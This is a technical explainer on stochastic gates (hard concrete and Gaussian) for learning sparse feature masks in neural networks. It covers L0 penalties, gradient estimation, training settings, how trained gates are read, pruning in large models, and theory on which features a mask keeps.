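# Stochastic Gates for Learning Sparse Feature Masks in Neural Networks

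## Feature masks and the question they answer

A stochastic gate is a random multiplier between 0 and 1 that is applied to one input, or one internal part, of a neural network. Training adjusts how likely each gate is to be open, and a penalty on open gates closes the ones the network doesn't need. Researchers use the method to make networks smaller and to find out which inputs a prediction depends on.

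MADELON, a synthetic classification problem from a 2003 feature selection challenge, is a typical case. Each example consists of 500 numbers and one of two labels. Five of the numbers are informative about the label and the other 495 are noise. Yamada and colleagues (2018), in *Feature selection using Stochastic Gates*, trained networks on 450 examples, fewer than the number of inputs. With so little data, a flexible network can fit accidental patterns in the noise. Even when it predicts well, its weights don't plainly show which five inputs matter. Someone who had to pay for each measurement, or who wanted to understand what drives the label, would want to identify those five.

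### Masks and the price of an open gate

Here, a feature is anything a gate can multiply. It can be an input variable, a pixel or a word, or something inside the network, such as a hidden state, an attention head or a single connection. A gate value of 0 removes the feature, and a value of 1 leaves it unchanged. The mask is the full set of gate values, and it is sparse when most of them are zero. If x is the input and z the mask, the network receives x ⊙ z, their element-by-element product. The ideal mask for MADELON has five ones and 495 zeros.

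A mask that keeps everything also keeps the five informative inputs, so there has to be some charge for keeping a feature. The natural charge is a count. The L0 count of a mask, written ‖z‖₀, is the number of its entries that are not zero, and training with an L0 penalty minimises

prediction loss on x ⊙ z + λ‖z‖₀.

Each open gate adds the penalty weight λ to the objective. At the minimum, a gate stays open only if closing it would raise the loss by at least λ.

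Minimising this directly is infeasible for all but the smallest problems. A mask of zeros and ones over D features can take 2^D forms, which for 500 features is about 3 × 10^150. Even if we knew that exactly five of the 500 features mattered, there would be about 255 billion masks to try. Each needs its own trained network, so at one second per network the search would take about 8,000 years. Gradient descent, the usual way to train networks, cannot minimise the count either, because the count changes in jumps and is flat between them. Louizos, Welling and Kingma (2017), in *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L0 Regularization*, met the same obstacle with the weights of a network, which may number in the millions. They made every gate random and penalised the expected number of open gates, which changes smoothly as the probabilities change.

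The lasso, an older workaround, is a form of linear regression that replaces the number of non-zero weights with the sum of the weights' absolute values (an L1 penalty). It sets some weights to zero, but it also shrinks the ones it keeps. For example, if a single weight's best value without a penalty is 3, the loss is half the squared distance from that value, and λ is 1, then the lasso minimises ½(w − 3)² + |w|, which gives w = 2. An L0 penalty instead adds 1 for any non-zero weight, so the total is 1 at w = 3 and 4.5 at w = 0, and the weight stays at 3. If the best value were 0.5, both penalties would set the weight to zero.

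The L1 penalty has further problems in neural networks. Yamada and colleagues point out that gradient descent with an L1 penalty on the input weights does not bring them to exactly zero in practice, so the user has to pick a threshold afterwards. If the penalty is on multipliers and the rest of the network trains at the same time, training can also reduce the penalty without removing any features. For example, halving every multiplier and doubling the next layer's weights halves the penalty but leaves the network's function unchanged. This rescaling does not change an L0 count, because the halved multipliers are still non-zero. But because the next layer can compensate in this way, the size of a partly open gate may not reflect how much its feature matters.

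### One mask or many, during training or afterwards

In MADELON the same five inputs matter for every example, so a single global mask works for the whole dataset. In a collection of photographs, the pixels that show a bird are in different places in different pictures, so a per-input mask, which differs from one example to the next, fits better. Very often a second network computes this mask from the input. A hospital can use a global mask to decide which blood tests to stop ordering, but not a per-input mask from a second network, because that network has to read all the test results before it can choose among them. That access also lets the network encode the answer in the mask itself.

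A separate choice is whether to train the gates together with the predictor or to fit them to a frozen model, whose trained weights stay fixed. In joint training, the network adapts to the features it is left with, so the method looks for features from which some network could predict well. With a frozen model, only the mask changes, so the mask describes the existing network, including any flaws it has.

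All four combinations occur in the literature. Yamada and colleagues train a global mask jointly with the predictor. *GRAFT* (2026) does the same in a model of survival times, where all subjects in a batch share one draw of the gates so that the mask reflects the population rather than the individual patient. *Locally Sparse Neural Networks for Tabular Biomedical Data* (2021) trains per-input masks jointly with the predictor, using a gating network that sets the gates for each sample. *Hybrid Autoencoders for Tabular Data* (2025) uses a similar gating network and, in its decision-tree component, gives each level of the tree a separate mask.

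Per-input masks for a frozen model are common in work on image classifiers. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) describes a method by Fong and Vedaldi that searches each input for a small set of features that preserves the classifier's output. The method relaxes each feature's membership in the set to a number between 0 and 1.

*Post-Hoc Feature Selection Layer for Neural Networks Interpretability* (Suwa, Silveira e Silva and Grisci, 2026) covers the remaining combination, a global mask for a frozen model. Its layer multiplies each input by a learned weight under an L1 penalty. The weights are not stochastic gates, because they have no noise and may exceed 1. A closely related layer trains jointly with the network, which allows a useful comparison. On a synthetic problem with 30 informative features out of 100, the 30 largest weights of the jointly trained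 layer belonged to exactly the informative features. The layer added to a frozen network identified about 91 percent of them.

That shortfall is ambiguous on its own, because the frozen network may really have relied on some of the noise. However, other attribution methods, applied to ordinary networks trained on the same data, scored between 96 and 99 percent, so the layer itself is probably responsible for much of the shortfall. The added layer also made the frozen network's predictions more accurate on this problem. A mask that improves a model has changed the model's behaviour to some degree, so it no longer purely describes the model.

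### Three meanings of "needed"

People who read a mask usually want to conclude that the model needs the features the mask keeps. "Needs" can mean at least three things, and the conclusion can be true in one sense and false in another.

Calling a feature relevant can mean that it carries information about the label, which depends on the data and not on any particular model. Yamada and colleagues measure this with mutual information, the amount by which knowing some features reduces uncertainty about the label, and look for the k features that together have the most. Their theory assumes that each feature in the target set adds information even when all the others are known. Suppose the label is 1 exactly when two fair coin flips differ. Neither flip alone helps predict the label, but each determines it once the other is known, so both meet the condition. If a dataset instead contains two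 copies of one useful measurement, each copy is informative alone but adds nothing once the other is known, so neither meets the condition. Yamada and colleagues concede that it is then unclear which copy to select.

"Needed" can also mean that the kept features suffice to reproduce the model's output. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* defines a set of features as sufficient for a single input if the average prediction stays within a tolerance ε of the original when those features keep their values and the others are drawn from a reference distribution. The definition therefore depends on the choice of reference distribution. A closed gate normally replaces the feature with zero, which may be an average value for one variable and impossible for another.

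The phrase can also mean that removing the feature changes the output. *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (2020) treats this as a matter of degree for a single feature value, measured by how often changing that feature alone yields a different output. For sets of features, *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations* requires more than a change in output. Removing a necessary set must bring the prediction close to the model's average output when none of the input's features are given.

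*Feature Relevancy, Necessity and Usefulness* (Capdevielle and Cifuentes, 2025) gives an example in which the meanings differ. A decision tree for recommending films uses duration, rating, year and whether the film is historical. It accepts a film from 2005 that lasts 90 minutes, has a rating of 0.85 and is not historical. The film's duration and rating together guarantee acceptance, whatever the values of the other two features. Its duration and year also guarantee acceptance together. No single feature is enough, and these two pairs are the only minimal sets.

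A mask that keeps duration and rating is therefore sufficient, and no sufficient mask is sparser. But changing the rating alone doesn't change the verdict, because duration and year still guarantee it, so duration is the only feature in the mask that passes the removal test. The year has the same standing as the rating, even though the mask leaves it out. An L0 penalty is the same for duration and year as for duration and rating, so chance may determine which pair a training run selects. The historical genre plays no part in the verdict on this film. We can't learn from the tree whether the genre carries information about what viewers enjoy, because that depends on the viewers.

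The example also shows that, of the three meanings, a sparse mask for a frozen model comes closest to identifying a small sufficient set of features, at least when the mask is trained to match the model's own output. Such training does not reward including the second of two interchangeable features, and it penalizes the larger set. An open gate in a good mask is therefore evidence that the feature belongs to one sufficient set, but a closed gate is only weak evidence that the model ignores the feature.

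On a realistic problem, learned gates can rank features very differently from a test that removes each feature and retrains the network. Deshmukh, Brenner and colleagues (2026), in *Gate-Based Feature Importance in Simulation-Based Inference for EEG*, trained networks to infer four physiological parameters of a brain model from simulated EEG recordings, summarized as seven statistics per electrode. A small gating network gave each statistic a weight between 0 and 1. For comparison, they removed each statistic in turn and retrained from scratch. Removing total signal power reduced accuracy the most, lowering R² by 0.21, about five times the next largest drop. The gate-based importance score ranked the same statistic last or second to last. Across nine training runs, the two rankings had an average correlation of about −0.6. The gate-based score multiplied the gate value by the size of the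 feature. With the gate values alone, the correlation was weaker but still negative (−0.30 for one gate design and −0.21 for the other).

These gates had no noise and no penalty for being open, so nothing pushed them to close, and the result does not apply directly to sparse masks. Rescaling by the later layers may partly explain the result, but Deshmukh and colleagues do not establish what the gates were tracking. Removing inputs and retraining the network is also a different test from removing them from a frozen network. If two inputs are identical and one is removed, a retrained network can learn to use the other and perform just as well, while a frozen network that relied only on the removed input may fail badly.

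### From pruning to interpretability

Stochastic gates of this kind were first used for pruning rather than explanation. Louizos and colleagues put gates on weights to prune them during training, so that networks would run faster and generalise better. In their experiments, all the weights leaving a neuron shared one gate, because removing whole neurons saves more computation than removing scattered connections. For this purpose, it hardly matters which neurons are removed, as long as enough of them are.

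In 2018 (published in 2020), Yamada and colleagues moved the gates to the input layer, where the goal is to identify which features to keep. They argued that the set of features selected by the hard concrete gate, the design from the 2017 paper, varied too much between runs, and they proposed a gate with Gaussian noise instead.

Captum, an interpretability library for PyTorch, has included both designs since version 0.6.0, which piwheels' *captum* package listing dates to 27 December 2022. Captum's documentation pages, *BinaryConcreteStochasticGates* and *GaussianStochasticGates*, list network pruning and feature selection as uses. The release notes, copied in Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of captum*, also include sample code that ends by printing the learned gate values "to see how model is using the inputs".

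## How hard concrete and Gaussian gates work

The simplest random gate is a coin flip. Gate j takes the value 1 with probability πⱼ and 0 otherwise, so training adjusts D probabilities instead of searching through 2^D masks. The objective becomes

average over masks z of (prediction loss on x ⊙ z) + λ(π₁ + π₂ + … + π_D).

The penalty is easy to minimise by gradient descent, because raising any πⱼ by 0.01 adds exactly 0.01λ. The prediction loss is harder to minimise. Its slope with respect to πⱼ is the expected loss with gate j open minus the expected loss with gate j closed, and each expectation averages over every setting of the other gates. With MADELON's 500 inputs, each average covers 2^499 masks. A computer can sample only a few masks, and each sample has gate j either open or closed, so it helps estimate only one of the two expectations. Yamada and colleagues note in *Feature selection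 using Stochastic Gates* that with few samples even the sign of the estimated slope is unreliable.

### Estimating the gradient of a coin flip

REINFORCE, a general method for such cases, multiplies the loss of each sampled mask by the slope of that mask's log-probability. For a single gate, the estimate is loss/π when the gate is open and −loss/(1 − π) when it is closed. These estimates average to the true slope but vary widely. Suppose the loss is 1.0 with the gate open and 1.2 with it closed, and π is 0.5. The true slope is −0.2, so gradient descent should raise π. The estimate is +2.0 half the time and −2.4 the other half. It takes about 120 samples to reduce the random error to the size of the slope, and each sample requires a full run of the network.

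Subtracting a baseline from the loss reduces the scatter. With a baseline of 1.1, both outcomes in this example give −0.2. But nobody knows the right baseline in advance, and when hundreds of gates flip together, most of the variation in the loss for any one gate comes from the others. Louizos and colleagues point out that the usual corrections need auxiliary models or several evaluations of the network.

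Straight-through gradients take less computation. The forward pass samples the gate as 0 or 1, and the backward pass treats that sample as if it were equal to π. The gradient estimate is the slope of the loss with respect to the gate value z, taken at the sampled 0 or 1. This estimate is biased, sometimes badly. For example, the loss (z − 0.6)² equals 0.36 with the gate closed and 0.16 with it open, so π should rise to 1. The slope of this loss is −1.2 at z = 0 and 0.8 at z = 1, which makes the average straight-through gradient 2π − 1.2. Gradient descent therefore settles at π = 0.6 instead of 1 and leaves the gate closed in 40 percent of draws.

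### A gate with a usable slope

A coin flip can be simulated by drawing a number u uniformly between 0 and 1 and opening the gate if u is below π. For any fixed u, the gate stays constant as π changes, except for one jump, so its derivative is zero or undefined. The reparameterization trick replaces this with a gate that varies continuously with its parameter once the noise is fixed. If the gate is μ + ε, where ε comes from a distribution that does not depend on μ, then raising μ raises the gate by the same amount. The chain rule then gives the derivative of the loss with respect to μ, and computing it for a single draw gives an unbiased estimate of the derivative of the expected loss.

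A continuous variable almost never equals exactly zero, however, and a gate at 0.001 has not removed its feature. Louizos and colleagues fixed this by clipping. They draw a continuous variable s and set

z = min(1, max(0, s)).

Draws below 0 become exactly 0, draws above 1 become exactly 1, and draws in between are unchanged. The expected L0 count is the sum over all gates of the probability that the gate's draw, s, is above 0. This sum is smooth in the parameters for any suitable continuous distribution. The estimate is unbiased only for this smoothed objective, which differs from the coin-flip objective because it includes partly open gates.

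### The hard concrete gate

The hard concrete gate starts from a coin flip written in terms of logistic noise. If u is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, then ℓ = log u − log(1 − u) has a logistic distribution. The coin flip opens the gate when ℓ + log α is positive, which happens with probability Sigmoid(log α) = α/(1 + α), where Sigmoid(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). The parameter α is therefore the odds that the gate is open.

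*Sparsifying Parametric Models with L0 Regularization* (Botteghi and Fasel, 2024) derives the same result from the Gumbel-max trick, a way to draw one of several options at random. The trick adds independent Gumbel noise to each option's log-weight and picks the option with the largest total. With two options, only the difference between the noise terms matters, and that difference follows a logistic distribution.

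The coin flip still jumps at zero. The binary concrete variable replaces the jump with an S-shaped curve:

s = Sigmoid((log u − log(1 − u) + log α)/β).

The temperature β, between 0 and 1, controls how steep the curve is. As β approaches 0, s approaches the coin flip and its gradient becomes useless again. For any positive β, s lies strictly between 0 and 1, so clipping it at those values would do nothing. Louizos and colleagues therefore stretch it first, to an interval from γ (below 0) to ζ (above 1), and then clip:

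s̄ = s(ζ − γ) + γ, z = min(1, max(0, s̄)).

The active probability follows in a few steps. The gate is above zero when s exceeds −γ/(ζ − γ). Applying the inverse of the sigmoid to both sides turns this into (ℓ + log α)/β > log(−γ/ζ), or ℓ > β log(−γ/ζ) − log α. Because the logistic distribution is symmetric about zero, the probability of this event is

P(z > 0) = Sigmoid(log α − β log(−γ/ζ)).

Captum uses β = 2/3, γ = −0.1 and ζ = 1.1 by default, the values from the 2017 experiments. At log α = 0, β log(−γ/ζ) is about −1.60, so the active probability is Sigmoid(1.60) = 0.832. The gate is therefore exactly 0 in 16.8 percent of draws. By symmetry, it is exactly 1 equally often, and it is between 0 and 1 in the remaining 66 percent.

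When u = 0.3, ℓ is −0.85. Dividing by 2/3 gives −1.27, the sigmoid of that is 0.219, and stretching gives 0.219 × 1.2 − 0.1 = 0.16, so the feature passes through at about 16 percent of its strength. When u = 0.1, s is 0.036 and the stretched value is −0.057, so the gate is exactly 0.

The slope of the gate with respect to log α is (ζ − γ)s(1 − s)/β if the stretched value lies between 0 and 1, and zero otherwise. At u = 0.3 it is about 0.31. If the loss falls by 2 per unit increase in the gate, this draw contributes −0.62 to the gradient for log α. The draw with u = 0.1 contributes nothing through the loss. The penalty still contributes, because its gradient depends on the active probability p, which is the same for every draw. The penalty's slope is λp(1 − p), or 0.14λ at the starting point.

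### The Gaussian gate

Yamada and colleagues replaced the logistic noise and the sigmoid with normal noise added to a learned mean:

z = min(1, max(0, μ + ε)), ε ~ N(0, σ²).

The standard deviation σ stays fixed, and training learns only μ. The gate is above zero when ε exceeds −μ, so

P(z > 0) = Φ(μ/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. At μ = σ = 0.5, where training starts, the active probability is Φ(1) = 0.841. The gate is exactly 0 in 16 percent of draws, exactly 1 in another 16 percent, and in between in 68 percent, so the two designs begin training almost identically.

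The Gaussian gate's gradients are simpler than the hard concrete gate's. The derivative of z with respect to μ is 1 if the draw is between 0 and 1, and 0 otherwise. The derivative of the penalty is λ times the normal density, λ exp(−μ²/2σ²)/(σ√(2π)), which is 0.484λ at the start.

The two groups disagree about which noise to use. Louizos and colleagues argue that rectified Gaussians approximate a coin flip poorly because a normal distribution has one peak rather than two. Yamada and colleagues object that the logistic distribution's heavier tails make gradients noisy and cause selections to vary from run to run. If the mean of the noisy variable lies three standard deviations below the point where the gate opens, logistic noise opens the gate in 0.43 percent of draws, about three times as often as normal noise (0.13 percent).

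### The training objective and algorithm

With either gate, the full objective is

average over the noise of (prediction loss on x ⊙ z) + λ Σⱼ P(zⱼ > 0).

Training alternates between drawing gates and updating parameters:

1. Initialise the network's weights and the gate parameters (log α or μ).
2. Draw noise and compute the gate values z.
3. Multiply the inputs in the batch by z, run the network and compute the prediction loss.
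4. Compute each gate's active probability from its formula, add them up and multiply by λ.
5. Update the network's weights with the gradient of the loss, and the gate parameters with the gradient of the loss plus the penalty.
6. Repeat from step 2. After training, drop the noise and fix each gate at its noise-free value.

For a frozen model, step 5 updates only the gates. In Captum, a gate layer handles steps 2 and 4. It returns the gated input and the penalty multiplied by its weight. The user then adds this weighted penalty to the loss.

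Under an exact L0 count, a gate would stay open whenever its feature reduced the loss by more than λ. With the smoothed penalty, the threshold depends on the gate's current position. Take a Gaussian gate with σ = 0.5, and suppose the loss falls linearly by g as the gate opens from 0 to 1. At μ = 0.5, 68 percent of draws fall between 0 and 1, where the loss has slope −g, and the penalty's slope is 0.484λ, so on average μ rises only if g exceeds 0.71λ. This threshold drops to 0.23λ at μ = 1 and rises to 1.67λ at μ = 0. Early movements therefore tend to reinforce themselves, which helps push gates towards fully open or fully closed. This can also close a useful gate too soon, because early in joint training the weights behind the feature are still nearly random and g is close to zero.

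### How noise lets a closed gate reopen

Without noise, a gate that closed too soon would stay closed. A gate equal to min(1, max(0, μ)) has zero slope when μ is below 0. Once μ drops to −0.2, for example, small changes to it do not affect the loss, so μ gets no gradient from the loss, however useful the feature has become. The network's weights for that feature get no gradient from the loss either, because their input is always zero.

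With noise of σ = 0.5, a gate at μ = −0.2 falls between 0 and 1 in 34 percent of draws. Each of those draws lets part of the feature through, which gives μ a gradient from the loss and the weights behind the gate some training. μ rises again if the feature lowers the loss enough, which at μ = −0.2 means g above 2.2λ, by the same calculation as before. At μ = −1, only 2.3 percent of draws give a gradient from the loss and the threshold is about 4.8λ, so a gate is less likely to recover the further μ falls.

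Yamada and colleagues call this a "second chance" and demonstrate it on linear regression with 64 inputs, 10 of them informative, and 60 training examples. They compared their gate with a deterministic version that had the same penalty but no noise. Without noise, an informative feature's gate closed early and stayed closed for the rest of training, whereas with noise it closed but reopened after about 4,000 passes through the data. A hard concrete gate can also reopen this way, because when its noise-free value has just reached zero, it still takes values between 0 and 1 in about 29 percent of draws.

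### Choosing the settings

The penalty weight λ has no natural scale, because it converts a number of features into the units of the loss, which vary between problems. Captum's default is 1.0, applied to the sum of the active probabilities of all gates. With two equally common labels, a network that ignores its inputs has a cross-entropy loss of 0.69, so at the default weight, keeping even one input that determined the label perfectly would add more to the penalty than it could remove from the loss. The usage example in Captum's documentation sets the weight to 0.01.

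Yamada and colleagues divide the sum by the number of features to keep the useful range of λ similar across datasets, and Captum offers this as an option. With 500 features, a weight of 1 on the average equals a weight of 0.002 on the sum. However, adding 500 columns of noise to that dataset would then halve the penalty on every gate, including those on the original features.

*Controlled Sparsity via Constrained Optimization* (2022) and other later work set a target number of open gates instead of choosing the penalty weight λ, which a Lagrange multiplier replaces and adjusts during training. The 2022 paper describes the sensitivity of results to a fixed penalty weight as "brittle". *Cache Me If You Can* (2025), which applies hard concrete gates to language models that process long texts, starts from the full model and gradually lowers the target, usually over more than half of training.

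The temperature β and the standard deviation σ both control randomness, but lowering β pushes a hard concrete gate toward 0 or 1, while lowering σ makes a Gaussian gate vary less. At log α = 0 and β = 0.1, a hard concrete gate is exactly 0 or exactly 1 in 88 percent of draws, about equally often, and only the other 12 percent carry any gradient from the loss. At μ = 0.5 and a tiny σ, nearly every draw of a Gaussian gate is close to 0.5.

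The standard deviation also affects the penalty's initial strength. Yamada and colleagues reason that the penalty must outweigh the loss gradient on irrelevant features, or those features' gates will move the wrong way. They chose σ = 0.5 because it maximizes the penalty's slope when μ is 0.5. At σ = 0.1, the slope is about 0.000015λ, more than 30,000 times smaller, and the penalty would have almost no effect until something else moved the gate.

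Captum initializes log α from a normal distribution with mean 0 and, in its Gaussian version, μ from one with mean 0.5, both with a standard deviation of 0.01. Each gate is then above zero in roughly five out of six draws. That may be too few for features that work only in combination. For example, with hard concrete gates at log α = 0, the gates for all five of MADELON's informative inputs are above zero together in only 40 percent of draws.

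A gate can also start almost fully open. In DiffMask, a small network selects which states to mask, and code for the method on Hugging Face sets that network's starting bias to 5.0, with the comment "fundamental for good convergence". With Captum's settings, log α = 5 would make a gate active with probability 0.9986 and exactly 1 in 97 percent of draws. The predictor would start with nearly intact inputs, but the gates would take longer to start closing because the penalty's slope would be about a hundred times smaller than at log α = 0.

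Several inputs can share one gate. A categorical variable with ten possible values usually enters a network as ten columns, and keeping only four of them makes little sense. Captum uses a list of group numbers to assign inputs to gates and counts each group once, whatever its size. Louizos and colleagues instead multiply a group's active probability by the number of weights in it.

That choice affects which inputs and neurons training keeps. In a network for handwritten digits with 784 inputs and hidden layers of 300 and 100 neurons, each input's gate controlled 300 weights, and each gate in the last hidden layer controlled 10. With the same penalty per weight in every layer, training kept 219 inputs, 214 neurons in the first hidden layer and all 100 in the second. With a separate λ for each layer, it kept 266, 88 and 33, and the test error rose from 1.4 to 1.8 percent. A feature may therefore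 be kept because the penalty on its gate is small.

Implementations also differ in how often they draw noise. Louizos and colleagues used one draw for each batch, which lets a program skip the computation for any neuron whose gate is closed but makes the gradients noisier. The algorithm of Yamada and colleagues averages over K draws and applies each one to all the examples. Captum draws separately for every example, so a batch of 128 averages over 128 draws for each gate.

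### Reading a trained gate

After training, a gate has two numbers that are easy to confuse. The active probability says how often the noisy gate was above zero. The noise-free value is the multiplier that the finished model uses. For the Gaussian gate it is μ, clipped to the range 0 to 1. For the hard concrete gate it is

ẑ = min(1, max(0, Sigmoid(log α)(ζ − γ) + γ)),

which leaves out the temperature as well as the noise. With the default settings, the two numbers compare as follows.

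| Gate | Parameter | Noise-free value | Active probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard concrete | log α = 2.40 | 1 | 0.98 |
| Hard concrete | log α = 0 | 0.5 | 0.83 |
| Hard concrete | log α = −2 | 0.04 | 0.40 |
| Hard concrete | log α = −2.40 | 0 | 0.31 |
| Gaussian | μ = 1 | 1 | 0.98 |
| Gaussian | μ = 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.84 |
| Gaussian | μ = 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.58 |
| Gaussian | μ = 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

Without noise, a Gaussian gate closes when μ falls to 0, where half of its noisy draws are still above zero. A hard concrete gate closes when log α falls to about −2.40, where 31 percent are. A Gaussian gate with an active probability (the chance that a noisy draw is above zero) of 0.4 is therefore closed, while a hard concrete gate with the same probability is slightly open. Selecting features whose active probability exceeds 0.5 gives the noise-free selection for Gaussian gates but may drop some features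 whose hard concrete gates are open. The sum of the active probabilities, which the penalty tracks during training, is not the number of features in the finished model.

Dropping the noise also changes the predictor's input. A noisy Gaussian gate averages about 0.20 at μ = 0, and a hard concrete gate averages about 0.10 at log α = −2.40, so the predictor receives some of these features' signal during training but none afterwards. The mismatch disappears only when the gates move far enough beyond 0 or 1 that noise rarely changes them.

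In synthetic experiments by Yamada and colleagues, the noise-free gate values converged to 0 or 1. When the signal was weak, training long enough to reach that point risked overfitting the network, so they recommend stopping early and applying a cutoff, such as 0.5, to the values.

In joint training, the next layer can compensate for a gate that stops at 0.5, but noise makes the compensation imperfect. Suppose a model has to reproduce a feature x with variance 1 from w·z·x, where z is a Gaussian gate with μ = σ = 0.5. If the gate were fixed at 0.5, a weight of 2 would reproduce x exactly. With a noisy gate, doubling the weight also doubles the noise. The best weight is about 1.32, which leaves 34 percent of the variance unexplained. Moving μ well above 1 removes nearly all of that error, so the noise pushes the gates of useful features toward fully open. If training stops at μ = 0.5 and the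 noise is then turned off, the model outputs only 0.66x, because the weight was fitted to the noisy gate. In a frozen model, the later weights cannot adjust, so a gate at 0.5 does weaken the feature.

Captum can also return gate values before clipping, and its documentation recommends using them to compare the importance of gates whose values fall below 0 or above 1. Gaussian gates at μ = 1.2 and μ = 1.6 both leave their features unchanged in the finished model. The gap between them may reflect a difference in usefulness, but it also depends on the learning rate and on how long training continued after the gates opened.

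### Hard concrete gates in large networks

The gap between noisy and noise-free gates became important in larger models. *The State of Sparsity in Deep Neural Networks* (Gale, Elsen and Hooker, 2019) tested hard concrete gates on the individual weights of two networks, a Transformer for English-to-German translation and ResNet-50, an ImageNet image classifier. On the Transformer, the gates were among the best methods at low and medium sparsity, but removing the smallest weights worked better at high sparsity. On ResNet-50, hundreds of runs produced no useful sparse model. Each run either kept the network's full accuracy and all its weights, or made it sparse and left it performing about as well as random guessing.

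Gale and colleagues call the train-test mismatch a peculiarity of the method. A weight whose gate is zero in 10 percent of draws counts towards sparsity during training, but its noise-free gate is open. They trained a Wide ResNet, another image classifier, with these gates on the smaller CIFAR-10 dataset. Its sparsity during training was comparable to the published result, but it had no zero weights once they removed the noise. They did not show that the mismatch caused the failure on ResNet-50, and the success on the Transformer suggests it is not the whole explanation.

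*Controlled Sparsity via Constrained Optimization* reports ResNet-50 models on ImageNet that reached their targets while keeping high accuracy, so the failure is not a general limit. With a target of 50 percent open gates, training ended at 50.2 percent. The comparison with the 2019 result is not exact, because these gates removed whole structures instead of single weights.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Deterministic Differentiable Structured Pruning for Large Language Models*, removed the noise. They freeze the language model and give each attention head or channel a learned multiplier, with negative values set to zero. A separate score between 0 and 1 stands in for the L0 count and sharpens during training until it is nearly a step function. Because there is no noise to reopen a closed gate, they pass straight-through gradients across the clipped regions. On models including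 Qwen3-32B, they report performance losses as small as 1 percent on downstream tasks at 20 percent sparsity, better than earlier methods. The multipliers can exceed 1, which helps pruning because the surviving values fold into the model's weights. However, the mask therefore rescales the components it keeps, so it describes an adjusted model rather than just a selection from the original.

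## What theory says about the features a mask keeps

### The penalty weight as a price

When gates are strictly on or off, λ is the penalty for each feature kept, and the best mask keeps a feature only if dropping it would raise the expected loss by more than λ. Suppose y = 2x₁ + 0.5x₂, where the inputs are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, and the loss is the squared error. Without x₂, the best prediction is 2x₁, and the expected loss is 0.5² = 0.25. Without x₁, the best prediction is 0.5x₂, and the expected loss is 2² = 4. The best mask therefore keeps both inputs if λ is below 0.25, only x₁ if λ is between 0.25 and 4, and neither if λ is above 4.

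At λ = 0.3, the gate on x₂ closes even though y depends on x₂. If the inputs were normally distributed and the loss were absolute error, dropping x₂ would raise the expected loss by 0.40, so the gate would stay open at the same λ. Changing the units of y can also keep the gate open. Recording y in centimetres instead of metres multiplies every squared error by 10,000, so the gate stays open for any λ below 2,500.

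The features a mask keeps also depend on which functions the predictor can express, as well as on the loss and λ. Suppose y = 2x₁ + x₂² and x₂ is standard normal. x₂ doesn't help a linear model predict y, so its gate closes at any positive λ. A flexible network's expected squared error would rise by 2 without x₂, so the network keeps x₂ for λ up to 2.

When inputs are correlated, the features a mask keeps also depend on whether the predictor can adapt. Suppose the inputs in the earlier example, y = 2x₁ + 0.5x₂, have a correlation of 0.9. A predictor that retrains without x₂ can recover most of x₂'s contribution from x₁, so the error rises by only 0.25 × (1 − 0.9²) = 0.0475. If a frozen model computes 2x₁ + 0.5x₂, setting x₂ to zero raises the error by 0.25. At λ = 0.1, joint training therefore drops x₂, while a mask for the frozen model keeps it.

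A global mask keeps a feature only if losing it raises the loss, averaged over the whole population, by more than λ. If a measurement matters for only one patient in ten, and losing it raises the loss by 0.5 for those patients, the average increase is 0.05 and a global mask drops the measurement at λ = 0.1. *Contextual Feature Selection with Conditional Stochastic Gates* (Sristi, Lindenbaum and colleagues, 2023) uses a second network to set the means of Gaussian gates from context variables such as age. The increase in loss is then weighed against λ within each context, so the gate can open for that tenth of the patients. The paper's example uses rotated images of the digits 4 and 9. The pixels that distinguish the digits move with the angle, so a global mask has to keep almost all of them, while gates that depend on the angle can keep a few.

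All these costs assume unlimited data. In a finite sample, an irrelevant input also lowers the training loss, because the model fits it to chance patterns. Yin, Ho and colleagues (2020), in *Probabilistic Best Subset Selection via Gradient-Based Optimization*, calculated the effect for linear regression with independent standard normal inputs. If m gates are open and there are n examples, opening the gate of feature k and refitting lowers the average squared error by an expected

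[(n − m − 1)βₖ² + σ² + B]/n,

where βₖ is the feature's true coefficient, σ² is the noise variance and B is the sum of the squared coefficients of all features whose gates are still closed, including k.

In the same example with 100 observations and noise of variance 1, opening x₂ lowers the error by about 0.26 when x₁ is already open. Opening an irrelevant third input lowers it by 0.01 if x₁ and x₂ are open, but by 0.0525 if they are closed, because there is then more unexplained variation to fit. Any λ between about 0.053 and 0.25 therefore moves all three gates in the right direction, on average over datasets. Yin and colleagues suggest starting with log(n)/(2n), which is 0.023 here. That is large enough to close the irrelevant gate once the informative gates are open, but too small to close it while they are closed.

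### Searching over probabilities instead of subsets

For on-off gates with an L0 penalty, searching over probabilities gives the same minimum as searching over subsets of features. The training objective is an average over masks, so it cannot be lower than its value for the best single mask, and setting each probability to 0 or 1 can reproduce that mask exactly. Yin and colleagues prove this for least squares, but the argument works for any loss. It does not apply exactly to hard concrete and Gaussian gates, which can be partly open.

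*Feature selection using Stochastic Gates* contains a similar result with a fixed budget of k features in place of λ. Yamada and colleagues start from the problem of finding the k features with the most mutual information about the label:

maximise I(X_S; Y) subject to |S| = k.

They replace the subset S with independent on-off gates z, where gate i is open with probability πᵢ:

maximise I(X ⊙ z; Y) subject to π₁ + … + π_D ≤ k.

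Yamada and colleagues prove that the problems are equivalent if some set S* of exactly k features meets two conditions:

- Each feature in S* adds information about the label even when all the other features are known: I(Xᵢ; Y | X₍all but i₎) > 0 for every i in S*.
- The features outside S* add nothing once S* is known: I(X₍outside S*₎; Y | X_S*) = 0.

The proof compares masks that contain S* with masks that do not. A mask that omits feature i of S* contains at most the information in all the other features, which is less than the total information by the first condition. A mask that includes all of S* contains the total, by the second condition. The information from random gates is at most the average over the masks they produce, so it reaches the total only if every mask contains S*. All k gates in S* must then be open with probability 1. This uses the whole budget, so every other gate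 must stay closed.

The size of S* must match the budget k. Suppose k is 1 and the label depends on whether two fair coin flips, coded as −1 and 1, differ (XOR). Neither flip alone gives any information about the label, so every subset of size one scores zero. But two gates that are each open half the time also meet the budget on average. Both are open in a quarter of draws, which gives 0.25 bits of information, so the best probabilities do not correspond to any subset. An L0 penalty avoids this problem because the minimum is then always at a single mask.

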